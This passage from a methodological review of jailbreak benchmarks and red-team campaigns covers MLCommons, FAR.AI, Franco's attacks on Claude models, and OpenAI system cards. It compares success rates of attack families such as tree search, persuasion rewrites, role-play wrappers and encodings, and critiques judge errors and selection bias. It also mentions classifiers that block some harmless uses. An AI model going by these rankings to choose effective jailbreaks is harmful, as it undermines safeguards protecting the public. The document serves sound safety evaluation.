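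The mean also depends on what counts as a separate attack. GPT-5.1's two worst results, 94% and 90%, come from two versions of one attack, published in the same paper. Counting them as one would lower the model's mean to 27.3%. The collection contains four such pairs, and each pair counts twice because every entry has equal weight.

The same pair affects Fang and colleagues' reported finding that the best search method depends on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that refine a prompt using the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try random variants. On GPT-5.1, the random variants did better, at 50.9% compared with 26.8%. But only five attacks in the collection use random variants, and two of them are the pair with rates of 94% and 90%. The other three average 23.5% on GPT-5.1, slightly below the 26.8% for attacks that use the target's replies, so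 the reversal depends on one paper's attack.

Differences between ways of presenting a request are larger, though they are also based on few attacks. The three attacks that turn the request into code or another formal structure averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that companies train commercial assistants to handle structured requests reliably, which gives these attacks more to exploit. They did not test this explanation, and both models come from OpenAI.

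The choice of attacks probably makes OpenAI's older models look less robust. Fang and colleagues took attacks from papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and for 28 of the 30 they checked their program against a published result for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Researchers seldom publish an attack that fails on the models they test, so the collection favours attacks that work on those two. GPT-4o's mean of 74.5% may partly reflect this selection. GPT-4o also judged its own replies.

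### The MLCommons benchmark

A failure rate under attack includes requests that the model would have answered anyway. To separate the two, MLCommons introduced the resilience gap in October 2025, in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. The gap is the safe-response rate on plain requests minus the safe-response rate on the same requests under attack:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{plain}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

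where NVR, the non-violating rate, is the share of replies that the judge considers safe. A small gap doesn't make a model safe. A model that gives unsafe replies to 30% of plain requests and 32% of attacked ones has a gap of two points, while one that goes from 1% to 8% has a gap of seven.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) gives the first full results from the new version. It uses 264 seed requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, from AILuminate's public practice set of about 12,000. The team sent the practice requests to 12 systems and kept those that at least two answered unsafely, preferring requests that most systems handled safely. Two people then picked short, direct requests that would be easy to rewrite. This procedure drops any request that all 12 systems refuse when asked plainly, even though those are the requests where an attack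 has the most refusal to overcome.

The benchmark covers eight open-weight models, which Maple and colleagues chose mainly by number of downloads. The three smaller models are Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the five larger ones are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. Maple and colleagues left out closed models because they wanted to control what happens to the test prompts and because some companies' terms forbid this kind of testing. The results therefore don't cover Claude or the commercial versions of GPT and Gemini.

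Twelve attacks from papers, practitioners and the wider community represent the eight categories in MLCommons' taxonomy. Each attack is static and uses a single message. Maple and colleagues scored 11 of them. Across all systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

That average combines strong and weak attacks. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and wrappers, which put the request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and two kinds of small wording changes were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. If each category used a similar mix of requests, the gap would have been about 25 points in a benchmark with only role-play attacks and about one point in a benchmark with only the weakest category.

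Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they supply a justification or an output format than when they alter the surface of the request. This fits the results, but encodings could also have had low success rates because some systems failed to decode the requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64.

The results for five of the 11 types of harm, in per cent, show how much the gap depends on the plain requests.

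| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

Under attack, results for all 11 types fall within eight points of each other. The gaps between plain and attacked requests differ by almost 18 points because the systems refuse plain requests about violence much more reliably than plain requests for sexual content. With the same systems and attacks, a benchmark limited to weapons and violence would show about twice the overall gap.

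The plain rate for each type of harm is also based on only 192 replies, from 24 requests sent to each of eight systems. The 1.56% for violent crimes is therefore three unsafe replies, and two mistaken judgements could raise or lower it by two-thirds.

### Three systems that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative resilience gaps, meaning that a smaller share of their replies was unsafe under attack than in response to plain requests. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. Since the mean across all eight systems was 7.57 points, the five larger ones must have averaged about minus half a point, so by this measure the attacks had no overall effect on them.

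Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't yet choose between them. The systems may have failed to understand or follow the rewritten requests. The judge may have failed to decode unsafe replies written in an unusual form. Or the systems may have recognised the attack and refused because of its form, much as Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request inside a well-known role-play prompt.

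Only the last of these explanations would be a real defence, and it would make the systems less useful if they also refused harmless requests in the same form. Applying the same attacks to harmless requests would help to distinguish the explanations. A refusal would suggest that the system had recognised the attack's form, while an irrelevant answer would suggest that it had not understood the request. Maple and colleagues say they may test for refusals triggered by an attack's form in future work.

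The attack settings may also help explain the small gaps. Maple and colleagues tried several settings for each attack and kept those that worked best on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1. Two of these models are small, and all three are older than most of the larger systems in the benchmark. Settings chosen for them may work poorly on other models, just as prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues found on Mistral worked poorly on Llama 2.

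### The evaluator's errors

A group of language models gave each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. For most types of harm, a 2 on either score makes the reply unsafe, so a reply that endorses the behaviour can count as unsafe without containing usable help. For privacy and sexual content, only the second score applies.

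To check the judge, people labelled 859 replies from 15 seed requests, ten attacks and 12 systems. Nine reviewers agreed well on whether replies in a first batch of 40 were unsafe (reliability 0.88), but less well on the two scales behind that verdict (0.54 and 0.63). One person labelled each remaining reply. Against these labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Maple and colleagues chose it as the best balance among the candidates, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer unsafe replies.

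These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. If a share $p$ of the replies is truly unsafe, a judge with these errors would flag a share

$$m = 0.836\,p + 0.379\,(1 - p).$$

Even if no reply were unsafe, $m$ would be 37.9%. But the judge flagged only 18.65% of replies under attack, 11.08% of replies to plain requests and 35.7% of replies in the worst attack category. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower in the benchmark than on the labelled sample, perhaps because the benchmark contains more clear refusals. The published error rates show that the judge misclassifies some replies, but they can't be used to correct the benchmark results.

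The judge's errors could also create a gap where none exists. If the judge wrongly flagged 11% of safe replies to plain requests and 19% of safe replies to attacked ones, it would produce almost exactly the published totals even if every reply were safe. That is an extreme case, and a large share of the flagged replies are surely unsafe. But attacks change the length and format of replies, and Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may vary with both.

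They hope relative grades absorb some of the error. A system's grade depends on its unsafe rate divided by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is rated "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is rated "Poor". However, false alarms push the ratio towards 1. Suppose a system gives unsafe replies 4% of the time and the reference 1% of the time, a ratio of 4. If the judge also flags 10% of the safe replies from both, the measured rates are 13.6% and 10.9%. The ratio drops to 1.25, and the system's grade improves from "Poor" to "Good".

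The judge also affected which attacks were included. Maple and colleagues excluded the only attack in their category for misleading framing after finding that the judge had a limitation in handling it, which they don't describe. As a result, one of the taxonomy's eight categories has no result. Removing an attack that the judge can't score is better than reporting a wrong number, but it biases the attack set towards attacks whose replies are easy to judge.

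### Why the smaller gap does not show progress

The gap for text-only systems was 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. The two versions used different systems, requests, attacks and judges, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the fall as evidence of safer models.

The mix of systems could account for much of the difference from the old result. The three smaller systems in version 1.0 have a mean gap of about 21 points, close to that result, and the five larger ones lower the average. Maple and colleagues had selected ten systems, aiming for five of each size, but two became unavailable when the hosting company changed its catalogue. Giving the two size classes equal weight would raise the overall gap to about 10 points.

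MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models it tested for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark matched its ordinary safety rating under attack. In version 1.0, three of eight models did better under attack than in ordinary testing. Outsiders can't check whether any one model changed between versions, because *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't name the models it tested. To measure progress, MLCommons would have to run some of the same models through both versions, or test new models with the old requests, attacks and judge.

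### Choosing prompts for their success

Some benchmarks select individual prompts as well as attacks. *Jailbreak Distillation* uses existing attacks and four small open models to generate a large pool of prompts from 200 harmful requests. It then tests every prompt on these four development models and keeps 500. The table compares four ways of choosing prompts from the same pool by their results on ten other models. These ten models form 45 pairs, and a pair counts as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of the two models' ASRs don't overlap.

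| Selection rule | Mean ASR (%) | Pairs separated | Requests covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1 | 39 | 95 |
| Prompts that break the most development models | 81.8 | 32 | 77.5 |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3 | 38 | 100 |
| Best prompt for each request, then the most effective of the rest | 80.3 | 34 | 100 |

The choice of prompts alone raised the mean attack success rate from 53% to 82%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often these models fail in use, because both depend on how strictly the tester filters the prompts. The strictest filter was also the worst for comparing models, because prompts that break nearly every model give them similar scores. It also removed more than a fifth of the harmful requests.

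Filtering on a few models could make related models look worse than others. To test this, the researchers removed all Llama models from the development set, rebuilt the benchmark and measured the ASRs of two other Llama models. They did the same for Gemma. The four ASRs fell by between 0.2 and 1.6 points, and one model moved up a place in the ranking. All four drops fit such a bias, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

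The ranking also changed little when the researchers rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts, with only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changing order. But none of these checks changed the set of attacks. In the invented example at the start of this section, new prompts from the same attacks would leave the ranking unchanged, while a new attack could reverse it.

### Sampling combinations of attacks

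Real attackers combine techniques, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The *AI Security Leaderboard* lists 67 building blocks: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 ways to transform the text or convert it to another medium, and six fixed follow-up messages. These form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. It left out adaptive attacks because of their cost.

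FAR.AI tested each combination in three stages for each model and each of five threat areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The combination had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then half of 24 new ones, and finally 75% of the full set of 72. FAR.AI calls a combination a universal jailbreak if it passes all three stages in at least one area. The table shows how many FAR.AI found in July 2026.

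| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the random sample and 1.7 times as many in the expert one. The weakest areas of these two models were also very similar across the two samples. Since both samples draw on the same 67 building blocks, we can't infer from these similarities how the models would rank under other kinds of attack.

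A count of universal jailbreaks is closer to a worst case than to an average. A model that complied with 70% of requests under every combination would score zero, the same as a model that refused everything. This suits FAR.AI's purpose of finding attacks that a malicious user could rely on, but it hides partial weakness.

The zeros also don't rule out undiscovered jailbreaks. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal, or 300,000 in a space of 100 million, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The expert sample adds to the evidence that universal jailbreaks are rare for these models, since it found none against them but was far more productive than the random sample against the other two.

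The judge's errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. In a check of 600 replies, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed the same share for every combination, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so at that rate even a perfect attack would score about 67% and fail the test. Hundreds of combinations did pass in other areas, so the judge probably misses fewer successes among the strongest attacks. Still, its errors may partly explain why no universal jailbreaks were found in biology for Grok 4.5.

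The results for Claude and GPT are less open to this doubt. People labelled 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same companies, and found no successful attacks, so the judge missed none in that sample.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the conditions as identical for all four models, but they differed slightly in the first stage. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level of reasoning, and the other two ran at a high level. FAR.AI considers models harder to jailbreak at higher levels, so the difference should have put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood the attacks, at a disadvantage.

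FAR.AI also reports that its random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It separately estimates the cost to an attacker who wants just one reliable jailbreak and screens candidates cheaply before testing them in full. The median across the five areas is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $925 and about $3,300 without the screening. The models stayed in the same order under every assumption FAR.AI tried, but the dollar amounts apply only to an attacker with its tools.

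### Who chooses and weights the attacks

The result of each of these benchmarks depends heavily on somebody's judgement. Fang and colleagues' selection of attacks depends on what researchers have published. MLCommons uses a taxonomy to spread its attacks across categories, but the number of attacks in each category still determines that category's weight. FAR.AI relies on its own list of techniques and, for a third of its combinations, on one person's experience. Even when every attack has equal weight, adding an attack to a category makes that category count for more.

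Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common attacks. Models also score higher for answering harmless requests, so a model's score could rise even if attacks work on it as often as before.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from the security startup's public red-teaming competitions. It reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On requests about chemical weapons in late 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Competitors choose attacks they expect to win with, so the collection may reflect the behaviour of skilled attackers better than a list of published papers does. Real attackers can make many attempts, which a single-attempt rate does not account for.

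No weighting suits every purpose. A company that runs a homework helper needs to know about hate and self-harm, which FAR.AI leaves out, while a government concerned with weapons may care little about the average over 11 types of harm. Publishing the full table of attacks and models, as Fang and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own weights. MLCommons publishes results by attack category only as averages over all eight systems, so its readers can't repeat the calculation that opened this section.

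### Development models that end up in the test

Attack settings tuned on a model tend to work better on that model than on others. MLCommons therefore has a rule against testing any system that helped to create or tune the attacks, but it broke the rule by accident. One attack used Qwen2.5 7B to write its prompts, and that model was also one of the eight systems tested. Maple and colleagues noticed only after they had collected the replies, and they kept both the model and the attack.

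They put a limit on the damage. Let $R$ be the model's unsafe rate over all 11 attacks, and suppose the affected attack succeeded every time. The other ten would then average $(11R - 1)/10$, so leaving out the affected attack would lower the rate by

$$R - \frac{11R - 1}{10} = \frac{1 - R}{10}.$$

For an unsafe rate of 30%, that is seven percentage points. Maple and colleagues calculate that this would not change the model's grade. But the limit covers only one attack. Qwen2.5 7B was also one of the three models on which they compared settings for all the attacks, so they accept that its gap may be too high. Because it is one of only three smaller systems, any upward bias in its gap also raises that group's 21-point average.

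### Secrecy and reproducibility

Maple and colleagues don't disclose which attacks they used, the attack prompts, the code, the models that make up the judge, or each system's results by type of harm. They say the material could help attackers, and that developers could train their models on it to raise their scores without making the models more robust. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. The concern is realistic, since GCG's prompts largely stopped working on GPT models after Chao and colleagues published them.

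This secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test. MLCommons keeps its records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack programs. FAR.AI offers an unredacted report to governments, AI developers and established security researchers. Such reviews can catch mistakes, but the people who run the benchmark decide who gets access. The secrecy is incomplete because MLCommons took its seed requests from a public set, though it plans to use private ones in future.

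Attacks are hard to reproduce from a written description alone. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the papers alone and once from the papers and the original code. The mean success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and one attack gained almost 49 percentage points. Small details that the papers omit, such as default settings, accounted for much of the difference. A laboratory that tried to repeat the MLCommons benchmark from its taxonomy could therefore get quite different results even if it guessed the right attacks.

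Publishing code helps attackers as well as researchers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system makes known jailbreaks easier to run at scale, but they released it with a call for responsible use.

A benchmark that is easy to rebuild could ease the conflict. The rebuilt version of *Jailbreak Distillation* shared no prompts with the original and ranked the models almost identically. A tester could keep the current set private and publish each old set, along with its judge and the models' replies, after replacing it. Outsiders could then check past results, and a model trained on the old prompts would still face new ones. Publishing the old prompts would reveal attacks that work on models in use, so the tester would have to hold back the most dangerous ones or give developers time to respond.

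## Red-team campaigns against frontier models

A red-team campaign concentrates on a few models and usually lets the attacker revise its prompts, whereas benchmarks such as MLCommons' run fixed attacks on many models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco, who heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, published the first results in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

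The campaign used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four kinds of attack. TAP searches a tree of revised prompts, PAIR revises prompts in a loop, and PAP rewrites each request once with a persuasion technique. One attempt with TAP is therefore a whole search, while one attempt with PAP is a single prompt. For the fourth kind, static attacks, Franco applied six ready-made transformations from *h4rm3l*, such as encodings and a role-play wrapper, one at a time. Five models from developers other than Anthropic judged the apparent successes, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four rated the reply harmful. The table shows success rates in per cent.

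| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAIR | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| PAP | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Static transformations | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

### What each attack would show by itself

A tester who ran only TAP would conclude that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are equally robust, since their totals differ by 18 successes in 7,826 attempts, and that Fable 5 is somewhat more robust. With PAP alone, Fable 5 looks almost immune, while Opus 4.8 fails seven times as often as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 fails 18 times as often. The static transformations alone would suggest that neither of the two models tested is very vulnerable.

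Pooling every attempt would make the comparison between models misleading. Static transformations make up 70% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 and nearly always fail, so including them would lower its overall attack success rate to 2.0%. Fable 5.1 was not tested with them, so its rate would stay at 8.2%. Fable 5.1 would then seem four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, when the ratio on the attacks used against both is 1.4. Franco avoids this by comparing the three models only on TAP and PAP.

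PAIR's results are harder to compare because a software fault stopped the Fable 5 campaign after 27 of the 55 subcategories, while the Opus 4.8 campaign covered 38. Franco calls the 4.70% success rate against Fable 5 a lower bound, but that is true only of the number of successes, since the rate could have risen or fallen with the missing subcategories included. The published counts imply that both campaigns fully covered two categories, privacy and ethical and social harms. In those two, PAIR succeeded 103 times against Fable 5 and 86 times against Opus 4.8. Much of Opus 4.8's higher overall rate comes from cybersecurity, which accounted for 134 of PAIR's 333 successes against it and two of those against Fable 5.

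Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones, but the results differ more sharply between attacks that give a request a plausible reason and attacks that disguise its letters or put it in a familiar template. Tree search does decisively beat encodings. But PAP, which is also static because it writes its one prompt without seeing any reply from the target, came close to matching TAP against Fable 5.1. PAP did better than TAP on criminal and economic requests, at 15.7% compared with 11.3%.

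The static result is also narrower than the name *h4rm3l* suggests, because Franco applied six public transformations one at a time instead of searching over chains of them. The 0.17% rate is good evidence that these six no longer work well on Opus 4.8, but it is not good evidence for Franco's interpretation that obfuscation has stopped working.

The paper also concludes that further rounds of search help the attacker little, because most successes come early. In TAP, the first round produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. These proportions are approximate, because the totals don't match the 393 and 685 successes behind the main results. But the later rounds nearly doubled the number of successes. The search also stopped after three rounds, and the easiest requests would succeed first in any case, so the experiment can't show how much a longer search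 would help.

### Topics

The models' weaknesses differ by topic as well as by attack. The table shows the combined success rates (%) of TAP and PAP for four of the ten categories.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Criminal and economic | 8.2 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Information and politics | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Child safety | 10.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

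With only cybersecurity requests, Opus 4.8 would look eight times as vulnerable as Fable 5.1. With only criminal and economic ones, Fable 5.1 would look 1.6 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had the lowest rate in eight of the ten categories. (The paper's text says nine, but its counts put Opus 4.8 slightly ahead on information and politics.)

The differences are larger within subcategories. Attacks about phishing and ransomware succeeded in 26.7% of attempts against Opus 4.8, three times against Fable 5, and never against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation. But subcategories contain as few as 28 requests, and picking the worst of 55 subcategories exaggerates the extremes.

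### Counting only answered attempts

Many attempts drew no reply at all. Across TAP and PAP, Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 on 76.4% and Fable 5 on 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing gets a lower attack success rate. If $a$ is the share of attempts that get a non-empty reply and $h$ is the share of those replies that the panel confirms as harmful, then

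$$\mathrm{ASR} = a \times h.$$

Franco also reports $h$ by itself. The table gives both rates in per cent.

| Attack and denominator | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| PAP, answered attempts | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Under TAP, Opus 4.8's rate is 1.7 times Fable 5's when all attempts count, but almost the same when only answered attempts do. Dividing each model's first rate by its second shows that Opus 4.8 answered about 84% of the TAP attempts and Fable 5 about 52%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes mostly from declining to engage. Under PAP, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 narrows only from 18-fold to 14-fold when unanswered attempts are excluded, so a difference in how often they reply can't explain it.

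The failure rate among non-empty replies depends on how a model refuses, because it counts written refusals but excludes empty ones. Suppose two cookery chatbots each receive 100 questions about repotting ferns, which they are supposed to decline, and each answers five. The first declines the other 95 in words. The second declines 50 in words and returns nothing for the remaining 45. Both fail on 5% of all questions, but among non-empty replies the failure rate is 5% for the first and about 9% for the second.

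Each model also answered a different set of requests. If Fable 5 left the most blatant requests unanswered, the set it answered is milder than the one Opus 4.8 answered. Comparing the models only on requests that all three answered would remove this problem.

The paper also does not explain what caused the empty replies. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers can stop the main model from responding to a suspected jailbreak. Franco accessed all three models through a hosted commercial service and states that the test did not model deployed safeguards such as output filters and monitoring. If Anthropic's classifiers were running anyway and caused some of the empty replies, the rate over all attempts measures the product with its safeguards, while the answered-only rate leaves out the effect of one of them.

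Anthropic also sometimes sends a request to a different model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card (the safety report published with a new model), Mowshowitz writes that a very broad range of biology questions put to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead. If that happened during Franco's campaign, some of the replies credited to Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8.

### Strict and lenient judging

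Franco kept each judge's verdict, so the success rates can be recalculated for any number of votes. The table shows the recalculated rates for TAP and PAP combined, in per cent.

| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| Two | 9.91 | 4.13 | 9.75 |
| Three | 8.68 | 3.53 | 9.35 |
| Four | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| All five | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

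Fable 5 ranks safest under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the two models are about equal under those rules. Opus 4.8 looks better than Fable 5.1 when three or more votes are required, and at four votes the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The order changes because the judges disagreed more about Opus 4.8's replies. Of the attempts on Opus 4.8 that at least one judge called harmful, 55% got at least four votes and 13% got all five, compared with 83% and 41% for Fable 5.1. Requiring five votes instead of four divides the rate in the table by about four for Opus 4.8 and two for Fable 5.1, although Franco writes that the factor is similar for every model.

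This may have more to do with the search than with the panel. The judges saw only attempts that an earlier scorer had flagged during the attack. Franco gives the share of these that the panel confirmed, so the number flagged can be calculated. In TAP, the scorer flagged about 1,230 attempts against Opus 4.8, of which the panel confirmed 54%, and about 730 against Fable 5.1, of which it confirmed 94%. When one vote is enough, nearly every flagged attempt counts as a success, so the success rate depends mostly on the scorer. Franco used the attacker model itself as the scorer only for TAP on Fable 5.1.

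Under the one-vote rule, the counts imply that TAP succeeded on about 15% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 9% against Fable 5.1. PAP, whose scorer did not change, succeeded on about 5% and 10%. The reversal therefore comes entirely from TAP. Its new scorer may have been stricter and missed successes against Fable 5.1, or the attacks may have produced clearer successes. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

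Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other four judges on the panel, confirming only 20% of the flagged attempts while the others each confirmed between 58% and 67%. A four-vote rule therefore usually requires all four of the other judges to agree, and a unanimous verdict depends mostly on Gemini.

On Opus 4.8, PAIR would have looked about three times as effective as TAP if judged by the scorer alone, but the panel found it slightly less effective. The scorer flagged about 49% of the PAIR attempts as successful, compared with about 16% of the TAP attempts. The panel confirmed fewer than one in six of the flagged PAIR attempts, or 7.66% of all PAIR attempts. An attack that revises its prompts until a scorer flags them tends to exploit that scorer's mistakes. Using GPT-4 to both select and score prompts may have inflated COLD-Attack's results in the same way.

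### The change of attacker and other limits

Different models wrote the attack prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which is the biggest weakness in the comparison between them. Franco used an uncensored version of Qwen3-32B against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer uncensored Qwen model against Fable 5.1. Better attack prompts could raise Fable 5.1's failure rate even if it were no weaker than Fable 5.

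Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. First, the two attackers are similar in size and lineage. Second, a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer, yet TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Third, a stronger attacker should help every kind of attack about equally, but the gap is huge for PAP and, Franco writes, exactly zero for TAP among answered attempts. The TAP gap is not zero in the paper's own table, which lists rates of 9.7% and 12.1%.

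The assumption behind the third reason is also doubtful. TAP can try another prompt if one is clumsy, but PAP gets only one try, so its success depends on how well the attacker writes that prompt. A better writer might therefore help PAP most, and PAP is where the gap is largest. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco has not done so and defends only the direction of the difference, not its size. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem.

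Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human judgement on a large sample. Franco read a small random sample of Fable 5.1's replies to PAP that all five judges had labelled harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning, then mostly supplied what was requested anyway. A keyword rule would have scored many of these replies as refusals, and so might a person who read only the first lines. But unanimous cases are the least doubtful, so we can learn little from this sample about replies that only four judges labelled harmful.

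The paper also gives no success rate for the 7,826 requests in their plain form. Some of its subcategories cover medical, legal and financial advice, where a model might give a reply the panel considers harmful without any attack. The near-zero rates for static transformations hint that the plain rate is low, but disguising a request can also prevent a model from understanding it. Without a plain rate, readers can't calculate a resilience gap or tell how much persuasion increased the success rate.

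### Developers' own jailbreak tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two jailbreak tests, both run without the classifiers that protect the model in production. One uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data, to check whether Astra also resists attacks from a new source. The score is the share of prompts that Astra refuses.

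A test set made of prompts that beat older models favours the newest model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all possible attack prompts, and the failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only prompts that beat the old model, the old one fails on all of them and the new one on 10%, even though they are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' low scores are expected for this reason. Holding out one attacker doesn't remove the bias if that attacker also wrote its prompts to beat the older models.

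The other test uses attackers that read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns. The model passes with a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the pass rate would be

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that fails on 1% of single attempts would pass 99% of the time with one attempt, 90% with ten and 37% with 100. This dependence on the number of attempts suits an evaluation of persistent attackers, but it makes the score meaningless unless that number is given. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, where the older models have no obvious disadvantage, unlike in the fixed set.

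The card describes the fixed prompts by area of harm and by the kind of model that wrote them, but it describes the multi-turn attackers only as products of internal red-teaming. It doesn't classify either set by style, persuasion technique or position. It therefore reports that Astra resists these attacks better than its predecessor, but not which attributes still allow an attack to succeed.

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the GPT-5.2 system card about nine months earlier, OpenAI used an adapted version of StrongReject, an academic test that inserts requests into known jailbreaks. It first removed the examples that all its models, including old ones, handled safely. It also traced some of one model's errors to faults in the grading. Because the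 attacks and the filtering differed, the two sets of scores can't show how much OpenAI's models improved over those months.

The improvement did not continue in the next release. According to the November system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A more cautious boundary makes a model refuse more often, but Franco's answered-only rates suggest that it doesn't necessarily make the model harder to jailbreak once it answers.

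Anthropic's public statements about jailbreaks concern severity and particular techniques, and it reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This is consistent with the 8.19% that Franco measured on the same model, because Franco counted every reply that the panel found harmful, regardless of severity. Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin for the model's classifiers and expects them to block some harmless uses, although they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

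*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique behind US export controls on Fable 5 "in over 99% of cases". This figure covers only one known technique, which the classifier is partly meant to stop. There is also disagreement over what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

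Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the current versions, are the same underlying model. But Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak rate for one in those areas wouldn't apply to the other.

### Outside tests with safeguards on and off

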